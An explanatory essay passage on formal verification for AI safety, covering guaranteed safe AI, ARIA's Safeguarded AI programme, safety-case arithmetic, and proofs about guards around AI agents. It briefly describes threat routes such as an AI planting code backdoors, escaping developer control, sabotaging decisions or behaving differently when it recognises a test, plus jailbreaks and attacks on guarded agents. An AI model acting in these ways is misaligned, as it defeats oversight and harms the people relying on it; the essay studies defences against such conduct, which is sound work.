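Making proofs easier to produce only helps once somebody has decided what to prove. For the car at the wall, one line was enough, p > 0. The equivalent for a chatbot, or for an AI agent that writes code and spends money, is much less clear. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general form for the answer. It is a position paper by 17 people, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

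### World model, specification and verifier

An AI system is "guaranteed safe" in their sense if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then works out whether, or how probably, the system meets the specification in the world model. Their definition sets three conditions:

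- The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee relative to the world model.
- The world model covers every potential future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of caution.

The guarantee may be a proof that the system always meets the specification. It may also be an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a limit that becomes exact as the computing time grows. An appendix gives a more formal version, which looks roughly like this:

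```
policy         π(observations and actions so far)  =  probabilities for the next action
world model    m(state, action)   =  a set of probability distributions over what happens next
specification  φ(π, m)            =  a number from 0 to 1
verifier       V(π, m)            =  the value of φ(π, m), or a range for it
```

The system passes if V(π, m) lies in a permissible range.

For the stopping car, φ could be the probability of finishing a trip without crossing the line. Suppose the brakes fail on between one trip in a million and one in 100,000, and every failure makes the car cross the line. If engineers know how likely each failure rate is, they can average over the range. If they don't, the world model has to include every rate, and the guarantee has to hold for the worst one, which makes it 99.999 per cent. Dalrymple and colleagues call the first situation Bayesian uncertainty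 and the second Knightian uncertainty, and they want world models to handle both. The dL models in the earlier sections contain only the Knightian kind, because they list what may happen without giving probabilities.

The world model may also be wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With half-second steps and an ε of one in a million, this lower bound is 99.3 per cent for an hour of driving and 49 per cent for a hundred hours.

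### Levels for each component

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the possible versions of each component by how much safety each version would provide if it worked. The three scales are separate, so entries in the same row don't belong together.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
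| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges go by intuition | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Test templates with randomised details |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Logic, with neural networks to recognise some human concepts | An automated search for inputs that cause failures |
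| 5 | None, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts that AI wrote and people audited | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same, starting where failures seem most likely |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what a finite search has missed |
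| 9 | | | A sound limit on the probability of failure, which a proof can reduce to zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Strong guarantees require a verifier at Level 8 or above. The proof about the car at the wall would be Level 10, and the ground robot's orientation proof, which has nearly 174,000 steps, would be Level 9. Dalrymple and colleagues consider Level 9 sufficient for proofs because people need to understand only the checker, which can be a few hundred lines long. A specification like p > 0 would be Level 3.

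Engineers have written world models by hand for aircraft and self-driving cars, and the paper puts this approach at Level 4 or 5. Writing models by hand may not work for systems that deal with the economy or with human users, so AI would have to produce those models. For example, a language model could write them as probabilistic programs, which people can read, or a neural network could learn from data how probable each candidate theory is.

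Human behaviour is especially hard to model, because an accurate model of a person would itself be a form of general AI. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of actions people might take and requiring the guarantee to hold for all of them. The dL models treat the car ahead the same way, letting it either brake or accelerate. A single system can also use models at different levels, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of its social effects.

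Proponents of world models argue that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. This is their reply to the objection that the world is too complicated to model.

### Writing down "harm"

A chatbot's specification might require that it never give harmful advice, but whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world. In the definition of harm that the paper offers as a starting point, each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and the context supplies a default utility, which represents what people would normally expect. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome with a utility below the default and a different action would have led to a better outcome.

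Suppose a patient's default utility is 0.8, and a chatbot advises her to stop taking a medicine. If she ends up at 0.3 but would have been at 0.8 without that advice, the chatbot has harmed her. It has not harmed her if her illness would have brought her down to 0.3 whatever the chatbot wrote. It also has not harmed a patient who stays at 0.8 when brilliant advice would have brought her to 0.95. To apply the definition, somebody has to supply the utilities, the default and a causal model of the patient, which Dalrymple and colleagues call "to put it mildly, a challenge".

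They also warn against replacing harm with something easier to measure. The substitute may track harm well in normal conditions but stop doing so once an AI system optimises for it. AI could help people write better specifications, for example by finding cases where two candidate specifications give different results. A similar comparison exposed many errors in CLEVER.

Sometimes the whole system is easier to specify than its parts. Nobody has formally defined what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but people can still define safety for the car as a whole. Other specifications are simple, such as that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain pathogens, or that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials.

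### After deployment

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system while it runs because the world model may be inaccurate. In their example, a self-driving car has to follow a full rulebook in the scenarios it was designed for. Runtime monitors check whether the assumptions about those scenarios still hold. If they don't, the car switches to a backup system that has fewer rules to satisfy and makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings. ModelPlex has a similar arrangement of monitors and a fallback action.

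Developers could also deploy a system for a limited time, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless they verify it again. Each verification would then have to cover fewer future steps.

### Proof as the only route

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, had taken a stronger position the year before. Both later contributed to the guaranteed safe AI paper. They argue that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can. Their argument goes like this:

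1. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in all models has a proof.
2. Even the largest computers have only finitely many states. Tegmark and Omohundro infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.
3. A sufficiently powerful AGI may find that way. If the AGI is malicious, or a malicious person controls it, it will use what it finds.
4. People therefore need technology for which a safety proof exists. They also need to have the proof, because an adversary can manufacture or manipulate other kinds of evidence.

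The central mechanism is proof-carrying code, a program that comes with a proof that it meets a formal specification. People would keep control of the specification, with help from AI. AI would discover the algorithms and write the code and the proof, but it wouldn't be allowed to write the proof checker. A checker for the proof language Metamath takes only 300 lines of Python.

In Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, neural networks would do the learning, and other AI systems would then work out what a trained network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. People would generally deploy this code instead of the network, because Tegmark and Omohundro consider neural networks too messy to verify easily. VerSAILLE, by contrast, verifies the network itself.

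Hardware would enforce the rules. "Provably compliant" chips would run a program only if it came with a suitable proof. Before a drone or a laboratory machine could act, secure hardware would check the action against a formal rule, which Tegmark and Omohundro call a "provable contract." "Meta-contracts" would control how people create and change these rules, for instance by requiring a vote.

Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate this with a terrorist group that tries to use AGI to make and spread a virus. The AI tool for biochemical design would not produce a design without a proof that it was safe for humans. If the group tried a different tool, the chips in the data centre wouldn't run it without a certificate. The DNA synthesiser and the drones meant to spread the virus would also require proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro would start by protecting nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then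 AI chips and the factories that make them.

An attacker might instead go after the hardware, so sensors would watch for tampering, and a device that detected it would erase its cryptographic keys or even destroy the dangerous materials inside it. Tegmark and Omohundro list several parts of this as open research problems, including how to prove that a sensor is accurate and how to limit the error when a formal model is used to represent a physical device. They expect the whole project to be expensive, and ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. The world's annual output was then about $105 trillion.

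### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding an attempt to build some of this. Its programme began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical settings, such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

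The plan has changed a lot since then. In November 2025, ARIA stopped a call that would have given £18 million to a team developing specialised machine learning. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so fast he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA put the money into tools for modelling and proof instead.

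ARIA then dropped a planned second round of cyber-physical projects and turned to cybersecurity. It had hoped to show that people could deploy AI much more safely than through a general-purpose chat service. But progress was faster than ARIA had projected, and it concluded that developers were making high-risk AI openly available. The first-round projects continue to their scheduled end. One team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of its processes.

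Nora Ammann, who also worked on the guaranteed safe AI paper, has succeeded Dalrymple as director. In her May 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by giving large groups of AI agents the tools to produce verified software and control systems. It is due to end in late 2027.

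The theory teams are defining languages for world models, specifications, neural-network controllers and proof certificates. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes a certificate as an argument that a controller combined with a world model satisfies its specification. A computer can check this argument efficiently. A dL safety theorem has the same form, with `ctrl; plant` combining the controller and the world model.

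Other teams are building a platform where many agents can work on proofs in parallel, and ways for people to audit the results. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people will have to review these with particular care.

Some of the certificates serve as invariants. A barrier function, for example, is a quantity that starts non-negative and can never become negative as the system runs. For the stopping car, m − x − v²/2b would work. It is the distance that would remain after the car braked to a standstill. When nobody can find such a formula by hand, Ammann suggests training a neural network to act as the barrier function and then checking it.

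ARIA's current £20 million call is for three to six teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. Each team would receive about £2.5 million to £3.5 million, and other teams would attack the results. The precedent is HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems such as a manned helicopter. The latest deadline that Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listed was 31 October 2026.

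### Verification in the Singapore Consensus

*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) places this kind of work within a much wider research agenda. The agenda was developed around a conference in April 2025 with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Contributors included Dalrymple, Tegmark, Russell and Bengio, along with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

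The agenda has three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling them after deployment. Verification is part of development, alongside specification and design. Song and colleagues define it as providing "qualitative or quantitative justifications or guarantees" that a system meets its specification, so proof is one of several forms of verification, and the result need not be a number. They also stress that technical solutions are necessary for safety but not sufficient.

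### What developers publish now

AI developers' own safety arguments currently rest on tests, monitoring and limits on what their systems can do. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether the company's deployed models might contribute to a later catastrophe by acting on goals nobody intended. It concludes that the risk is very low but not fully negligible.

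The report covers nine ways the model Claude Opus 4, or similar future models, could cause such damage. According to a review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, these include planting backdoors in code, escaping from the company's control and sabotaging decisions in major governments. For each, Bowman and colleagues name factors that reduce the risk and estimate how strong each factor is. They also make three general claims that count against sabotage.

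Anthropic has since published further reports, which outside reviewers have not always found convincing. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support this.

Anthropic claimed in a later report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

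Dalrymple and colleagues regard tests as useful but insufficient. They point out that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways round its safety measures within a day of its release. Test results also depend on conditions staying the same. A self-driving car may have a good record until human drivers get used to it and start driving more aggressively around it. An AI system might even recognise a test and behave differently.

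Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that developers have to pay for thorough tests again with every new system but could reuse specifications and verification methods. Until those exist, they want developers to use the best methods available, including tests, and to keep several layers of protection.

### Counterparts to a hybrid-systems proof

The table matches the parts of a hybrid-systems proof to their closest counterparts in the proposals. Tegmark and Omohundro mention loop invariants only as hints that people have to give an existing program verifier.

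| Part of the proof | Guaranteed safe AI | Provably safe systems | Safeguarded AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | World model | Formal models of devices, their surroundings and possible attackers | World model |
| Controller | The AI system's policy | Proof-carrying code | Main controller, which may be a neural network |
| Safe states | Safety specification | Formal specification, which a provable contract enforces | Specification, for example an upper limit on the probability of harm |
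| Invariant | **None named** | **None named** | Certificate, such as a barrier function |
| Monitor | Runtime check for signs that the world model is inaccurate | Hardware that checks each action in advance, and sensors that detect tampering | Runtime check of observations against the world model |
| Fallback | Backup system | **None named**, beyond blocking the action and disabling a device after tampering | Backup controller |

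## Which lessons carry over to AI safety cases?

Most parts of a hybrid-systems proof have counterparts in the proposals for AI, so some of the practical lessons may carry over. Five have good support in the record: proving an envelope instead of the controller, keeping the trusted base small and listing it, designing the system so that people can verify it, monitoring the assumptions that sensors or logs can check, and budgeting for maintenance. Each holds only for AI systems with certain features, and its value depends on what a theorem contributes to a safety case.

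### From a conditional theorem to a chance of harm

Suppose a proof shows that a system does no harm as long as assumptions A1 to An are all true. Harm then requires at least one false assumption or a mistake in the proof, which gives a simple bound:

```
P(harm)  ≤  P(A1 fails) + … + P(An fails) + P(proof or checker is wrong)
```

Every term in the bound must cover the same period, such as a year of operation. If each of 20 assumptions has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the bound is 20 per cent, even with a flawless proof. To lower it to 1 in 10,000, each assumption can have at most a 5 in a million chance of failing, and that figure includes no allowance for a mistake in the proof.

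The bound holds however the failures are related. If they are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 assumptions fails is 18.2 per cent, so the bound is only slightly pessimistic. If they always occur together, the chance is 1 per cent. A false assumption also need not cause harm. A car with weaker brakes than its model assumes is in danger only when it has to stop near the limit. A safety case that uses a lower figure than the bound needs evidence about how the failures are related or how often a false assumption leads to harm.

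A better prover barely changes such a sum. If it cuts the chance of a mistake in the proof from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, the total falls from 20.1 per cent to just over 20 per cent.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, apply the same arithmetic, under the name "sum of doubts", to part of a published safety case for an advanced AI model. The claim in that part is that if the model enables a new kind of cyberattack, the developer will notice and take it offline within seven days. Monitoring has to detect the attack within a day, staff have to update the safety case within five days, and the shutdown may take one more day. These steps and the supporting claims make up seven components. For 95 per cent confidence in the whole, each component needs about 99.3 per cent, which Barrett and colleagues expect to be extremely difficult to achieve.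 With illustrative values between 60 and 90 per cent for the components, the method gives no confidence in the whole. They list independence among the method's assumptions, but the inequality doesn't need it.

A more thorough safety case can therefore look worse. A team that lists 20 assumptions gets a higher bound than one that lists five and overlooks the other 15.

A proof can also make test results stronger evidence of safety. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that if all we know about a system is that it has run for n hours without failing, the chance of another n hours without failure is only about even. Airliners may have at most about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, so testing alone would take around 115,000 years. If engineers are already 95 per cent confident that the system contains no dangerous faults,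 n hours without failure make another 10n likely. They can then test for 10,000 hours, deploy a few copies for a total of 100,000 hours, and use that experience to justify the next stage.

A total doubt of 5 per cent, divided equally among 20 assumptions, allows 0.25 per cent for each. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that this method may not apply to AI components, because it depends on good reasons to believe the system is free of faults, and nobody understands how these components work well enough to give those reasons.

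### Recording assumptions and doubts

*Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases* (2019) traces safety cases back to the regulations that followed the 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear site in Britain. Early safety cases were written in ordinary prose, which made it hard to see which evidence supported which claim. Many engineers now draw them as diagrams. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) describes goal structuring notation as the widely adopted choice. It has separate symbols for goals, evidence, context and assumptions. Claims-arguments-evidence is a popular alternative.

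Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby developed, also records doubts, which it calls defeaters. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) ties confidence to the number and severity of the doubts that a team has considered and dealt with. Part of a case for the stopping car might look like this:

```
Claim         The car never passes the line on this site
  Claim       In the model, x ≤ m after every run
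    Evidence  KeYmaera X proof
  Claim       The brakes always achieve 6 m/s²
    Evidence  Brake tests
    Doubt     All the tests took place on dry roads
  Claim       The controller runs at least every 0.5 s
    Evidence  Timing measurements
```

The proof's assumptions appear here as claims that need their own evidence. Even though the proof is correct, the claim about the brakes and every claim above it count as unsupported until the team refutes the doubt about dry roads, changes the car or explicitly accepts the remaining risk.

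Some evidence suggests that this helps people find problems. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 practitioners from industries such as cars, aviation and defence. All relied on review, and 12 had used defeaters. One practitioner's team had already produced safety cases for several releases of a product when it tried looking for defeaters. The team found about 25 problems that the earlier cases had missed, and about 12 of them were hard to fix.

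Numerical confidence was much less popular. Only two of the 19 had used it on a real system, and 13 had a negative opinion of it. Some thought a number with no basis was worse than no number, because managers might trust it. The most common barrier to assessing confidence by any method was the extra work.

These are opinions and recollections, and the earlier studies the paper reviews also rely on interviews or questionnaires. None of this evidence shows that systems with better-documented doubts have fewer accidents. The bound is therefore more useful for deciding which assumption to work on next than for showing a regulator how safe a system is.

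### Guards around an AI that nobody has to trust

Showing that a controller stays inside an envelope was often much easier than showing that the controller itself was safe, and for neural networks it was sometimes the only practical option. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend much the same approach for AI in general. Under what they call the dependability perspective, developers trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with guards, which are simpler components that check its behaviour and can override it. The alternative, which they call the trustworthiness perspective, is to seek confidence in the AI itself.

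They give the example of a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check its position, and a conventional guidance system can take over if it strays. The AI that flies the drone can be completely opaque.

A self-driving car is harder to guard because the guard needs the locations of pedestrians, and usually only another AI system can provide them. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona detected a woman walking a bicycle 5.6 seconds before it hit her. Its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, so it never correctly predicted her path. A guard that used the same information would also have lacked a correct prediction, even if the guard itself had been perfectly verified.

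Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight arrangements. "Assured" in the table means that people can justify strong confidence in the whole system by conventional methods.

| Checks around the AI | Assured? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Conventional backup, such as emergency braking | Yes, but it may intervene too often or too abruptly |
| Guard that checks actions against the AI's own picture of the world | No |
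| That guard plus a conventional backup | Yes, and the backup has less to do |
| Guard with a separate picture of the world, also built by AI | No |
| Guard and AI that share a picture built by several different perception systems | Weakly |
| Shared picture, guard and conventional backup | Yes, and the backup has even less to do |
| Shared picture, guard and several backups, each for particular surroundings | Yes, if a reliable detector picks the right backup |

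Every arrangement with strong assurance has a conventional backup as its last layer. Nuclear power stations are similar. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within safe bounds, and a highly assured shutdown system takes over if both fail. The limitation system reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are expensive.

Multiplying the failure rates of such layers is valid only if the layers fail independently. Two independent systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands fail together once in 100 million. But some situations are hard for every perception system, and Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to show that the failures are independent.

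The envelope lesson therefore carries over to AI systems when a simple program can judge their actions using information that doesn't come from AI, and when there is a safe alternative to any action it rejects. General-purpose language models often don't meet the first condition. If somebody asks a chatbot to rewrite an essay, a guard can't tell whether the chatbot is helping a non-native speaker or a plagiarist. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that the developers of such models let companies that build specific applications add their own guards.

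Designers can sometimes arrange for these conditions to hold. For example, giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track removes the need for the sophisticated perception it would require on a shared road. The ground robots, which could always brake, were likewise easier to verify than ACAS X, whose designers had not planned for proof.

### A proof about the boundary around an agent

Software agents are easier to guard than cars in one respect. An agent acts by sending requests to ordinary software, such as to read a file or run a tool, so the guard can read each request exactly and doesn't have to recognise pedestrians as a car's guard does. Moon and Varshney (2026) use this in *Containment Verification* to prove a theorem about PocketFlow, an agent framework of about 100 lines. They wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

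The proof treats the AI as a procedure that may return any action at all. In the notation of the car example, the arrangement looks roughly like this:

```
agent     =  action := *
boundary  =  (?(policy allows action); carry it out)
             ∪  (?(policy forbids action); do nothing)

start state  →  [(agent; boundary)*]  every effect so far obeyed the policy
```

The arbitrary assignment plays the same role as `v := *` in the car's control envelope. The proof does not depend on the AI's training, abilities or intentions. The policy allows the agent to read files only in its workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. If the approved tools are a calculator and a search engine, a request to send an email has no effect.

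To connect this policy to the program, Moon and Varshney use refinement. They define an abstract machine that has little in it besides the policy, and prove four things:

- **Abstract safety.** Every step of the abstract machine obeys the policy, whatever actions arrive.
- **Matching start.** The program and the abstract machine start in corresponding states.
- **Matching steps.** For every step that the program takes in response to an action, the abstract machine has a corresponding step for the same action, and the two end in corresponding states.
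- **Preserved safety.** If the abstract step obeys its version of the policy, the program's step obeys the concrete version.

The proof of the theorem goes through a run one step at a time. The two machines start in matching states and each step keeps them matched, so the program obeys the policy at every step, for every possible sequence of actions. Proving that the steps match also requires an invariant, which includes the limit on the step count and a condition that keeps the recorded history consistent with that count. A corollary extends the result to the deployed system, assuming that every outside effect available to the agent passes through this boundary.

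Moon and Varshney had language models do most of the proof work. They built an automated pipeline from two Claude models and ran it four times on two example agents. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, and Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through an agent. They don't report how much human effort went into the pipeline, its templates or writing PocketFlow, so these numbers don't yield a verification burden ratio.

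The pipeline also produced a vacuous specification. One agent retrieves documents from an approved list, but the pipeline's starting template had fields only for files and tools. When the language model could see the agent's code, it left the list of tool calls empty. The rule "every tool call is on the approved list" was then true because there were no tool calls, and nothing in the proof restricted which documents the agent read. When the model couldn't see the code, it treated each document as a tool call, so the rule applied to the documents.

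The pipeline checks for this kind of problem by deliberately damaging a proof and making sure that Dafny rejects it. Both versions passed because the checks tested a different part of the proof, so somebody had to read the specification to notice the problem.

For a framework of this size and three simple rules, a careful reviewer might have been about as confident without a proof. A proof should help more with large frameworks, which Moon and Varshney leave to future work. Their theorem also has no counterpart to the car's plant. It establishes that the agent uses only approved tools, so the safety case needs a separate argument that those tools can't do serious harm.

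### What these proofs still take on trust

Other researchers have published proofs about the software around AI agents in the past few months. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checks every tool call by a customer-service agent against rules written in Lean. A rule can refer to earlier events, for example by requiring the agent to look up an order before changing it. The paper proves that the checker allows a call only if the call satisfies the rules as interpreted in temporal logic.

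*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) is about agents that can run arbitrary commands on a computer. The system runs each command in isolation, determines its effects, and keeps them only if the policy allows them. *PerMIT* (2026) is about agents' long-term memory.

| Proof | What it establishes | What still has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Moon and Varshney | The framework's effects obey the policy | The policy, the correspondence between the two machines, Dafny and its compiler, the code that turns the AI's output into actions, and the assumption that every effect passes through the boundary |
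| Sankar and colleagues | The program allows only calls that satisfy the rules | The rules, Lean, the software that reports the state of the database, the records of customers' consent, and the assumption that every call passes through the check |
| Sistla and colleagues | Policies combine as intended, and a refused action leaves the security records unchanged | The policy, Lean and its compiler, the operating system, the isolation and tracing software, the network proxy, and the translation of observed behaviour into modelled actions |
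| *PerMIT* | Certain attacks can't affect an agent's decisions through its memory, in the model | Lean, the match between the model and the deployed software, and several results with proofs only on paper |

None of these lists includes the AI itself, which is a major advantage over any argument that depends on the AI's training. But the list grows as the agent gets more freedom. An agent with four kinds of action needs little interpretation, whereas the effects of an arbitrary command are hard to describe. Sistla and colleagues tested their translation on many generated examples but did not prove it correct. Moon and Varshney warn that a boundary that offers a general command line gives hardly any guarantee of its own.

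Some systems put AI back into the trusted base. *Lean4Agent* (2026) describes a Lean library for agent workflows in which a language model helps judge whether each step met its conditions. A proof that depends on those judgements is no more reliable than the judgements themselves.

The experiments by Sankar and colleagues show what a guard of this kind costs and what it misses. They wrote 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines of Lean. An AI drafted the rules and people corrected them. Five small language models then worked through customer-service tasks:

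| | No guard | Guard that only refuses | Guard that explains refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Episodes in which an AI judge saw a breach of the written policy | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

Without the guard, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that changed something and broke the rules. In the two guarded versions, the guard blocked all 1,613 forbidden calls that the agents attempted. Some of the remaining breaches are mistakes by the judge, and others violate requirements that the Lean rules leave out, a gap that no proof about the checking program would reveal.

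A stricter policy interfered far more with legitimate tasks. In a second set of tests, the agents could read data but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, but the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. Similarly, the car with a shield avoided every crash but usually lost the car it was following. The guard did not reduce the agents' success on telecom tasks, which rarely required changes.

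The guard also can't prevent harm contained in the agent's written answer. In customer service and travel, attacks of this kind succeeded in 30.2 per cent of episodes with the guard and 41.0 per cent without it.

For agents, the safe alternative is usually to do nothing, but that can cause harm. If an agent cancels a customer's flight and then can't book the new one, doing nothing leaves the customer stranded. The rules would have to treat the cancellation and the new booking as a unit, just as the stopping car's guard has to account for a full control cycle.

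### Which assumptions can a monitor check?

A runtime monitor with a fallback action can reduce how much an assumption adds to the sum. If an assumption has a 1 per cent chance of failing, and the monitor and fallback prevent harm in all but 1 in 2,000 of those failures, the assumption contributes 5 in a million, which is what the target of 1 in 10,000 required. This works only if the monitor can detect the failure before it causes harm and the fallback does not depend on the assumption that failed.

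Software around an agent can count steps, compare a database before and after a call, and detect missing information. Sankar and colleagues' program rejects a call if a rule needs data that are missing or malformed, much as VeriPhy's robot software switched to its fallback when a comparison came out as unknown.

Some assumptions have no such signal. For example, no log entry appears when someone writing a policy forgets a rule. Barrett and colleagues describe a related difficulty with the seven-day shutdown claim. The developer relies on monitoring because nobody can predict new kinds of attack, but that also means nobody can be sure the monitoring would detect them. Monitoring works best for assumptions that people can state precisely, such as a maximum delay or a list of permitted effects.

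### Maintenance when the model keeps changing

AI developers replace their models often, so it matters which parts of a safety case still hold for the new model. A theorem that covers every possible action, such as Moon and Varshney's, would hold without any change, whereas developers have to redo a proof about a particular neural network after retraining it. This advantage lasts only as long as the boundary changes less often than the model, because a new tool needs new rules and a wider interface adds cases to the proof.

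Test results are less likely to carry over to a new model. The completion rates in the customer-service experiment were measured on five particular models, and another model might trigger the guard more often or write more harmful answers. After replacing a model, a team could keep the theorem but would have to repeat these measurements. If it also added a tool, it would have to review the policy and rerun the proof, and the review would probably take more human time than the rerun.

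To plan this work, the team needs to know which evidence supports which assumption. *ACCESS* (2024), a proposal for linking safety cases to engineering documents, cites a study that found practitioners mostly trace the effects of a change by hand, sometimes without any record of what depends on what. A prover automatically identifies the broken steps of a proof, but most safety cases have no automatic way to identify outdated evidence, such as an outdated brake test.

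## Where does the comparison break down?

The stopping car's proof rests on a few lines of physics and a one-line definition of safety. Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anybody can supply either for a system that gives advice, negotiates or designs proteins. Some of the obstacles they raise involve work that people know how to do but that takes too many hours or too much computing power. Others are problems of definition or measurement, where nobody knows which formula to write down or which quantity to measure. Better AI should reduce the hours and computing power needed, but faster proving doesn't help when people can't specify what to prove.

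Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, draw a similar line for software that AI agents write:

```
P = the program
R = the written requirements      I = what people actually want
M = the model of the surroundings W = the world the program runs in

A proof shows:   P satisfies R in M
People need:     P satisfies I in W
```

A proof can establish whether P satisfies R in M, but not whether R captures I or M matches W. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify those last two conditions in an open, changing world, though they allow exceptions for tightly bounded tasks. For example, an 8-bit adder has to output (x + y) mod 256 for each of 65,536 pairs of inputs. If that is all anybody wants from it, both conditions can be certified. If somebody also cares about its power consumption, R and M have to cover that too. The cars and aircraft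 in the earlier sections have tasks that are less tightly bounded than the adder's but more tightly bounded than a chatbot's.

### Equations for cells and people

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs work on symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for the physical world. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to check the onboard software for internal bugs but had no proof that the rover would land safely. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for roughly 20 per cent of the risk, so perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

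Biology is harder still. Dickson thinks that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a whole human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of this kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. A whole-body simulation would also need a starting state. When researchers at Google mapped one-millionth of a human brain, the data came to 1.4 petabytes.

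Omohundro has replied that physicists already know the laws behind everyday events, and that every branch of engineering has simplified models and design rules that work. Other supporters of guaranteed safe AI add that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, a model may specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, and a proof can use that limit without the exact temperature.

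The hybrid-systems record supports this reply for starting data. The stopping car doesn't need an exact position reading, because 2 m of extra distance covers a position error of up to 2 m. Engineers can also measure the weakest braking rate instead of deriving it from particle physics. But this works because a formula turns the braking rate into a stopping distance. Nobody has a comparable formula that turns limits on a person's state of mind into a limit on what a persuasive message could make them do.

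DNA synthesis machines became the test case in this debate, because Tegmark and Omohundro wanted proofs that what such machines make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that this asks for something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. (He maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, and says he likes formal verification.)

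Omohundro answers that he had a much narrower check in mind. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. Comparing a sequence with a list is easy to specify, although protecting the machine from tampering is harder. The board would then have to make all the biological judgments, and researchers couldn't order a new sequence until the board had approved it.

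Supporters have also suggested a check that does involve biology. For each protein that a virus's genes encode, a computer would model whether it could help the virus through the outer membrane of a human cell. If none could, the virus can't infect people. This replaces an impossible simulation with many small ones, but it also rejects some useful gene therapies. It is a good example of a conservative model, but it tests only for human infection, so it would pass other harmful sequences, such as the genome of a virus that destroys wheat.

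### The price of caution

A conservative model can easily become too conservative to use. In their work on "verified AI", Sanjit Seshia and other formal-methods researchers warn that if a model lets the surrounding cars do anything, an accident may always be possible. The verifier then produces so many false alarms that its results are useless.

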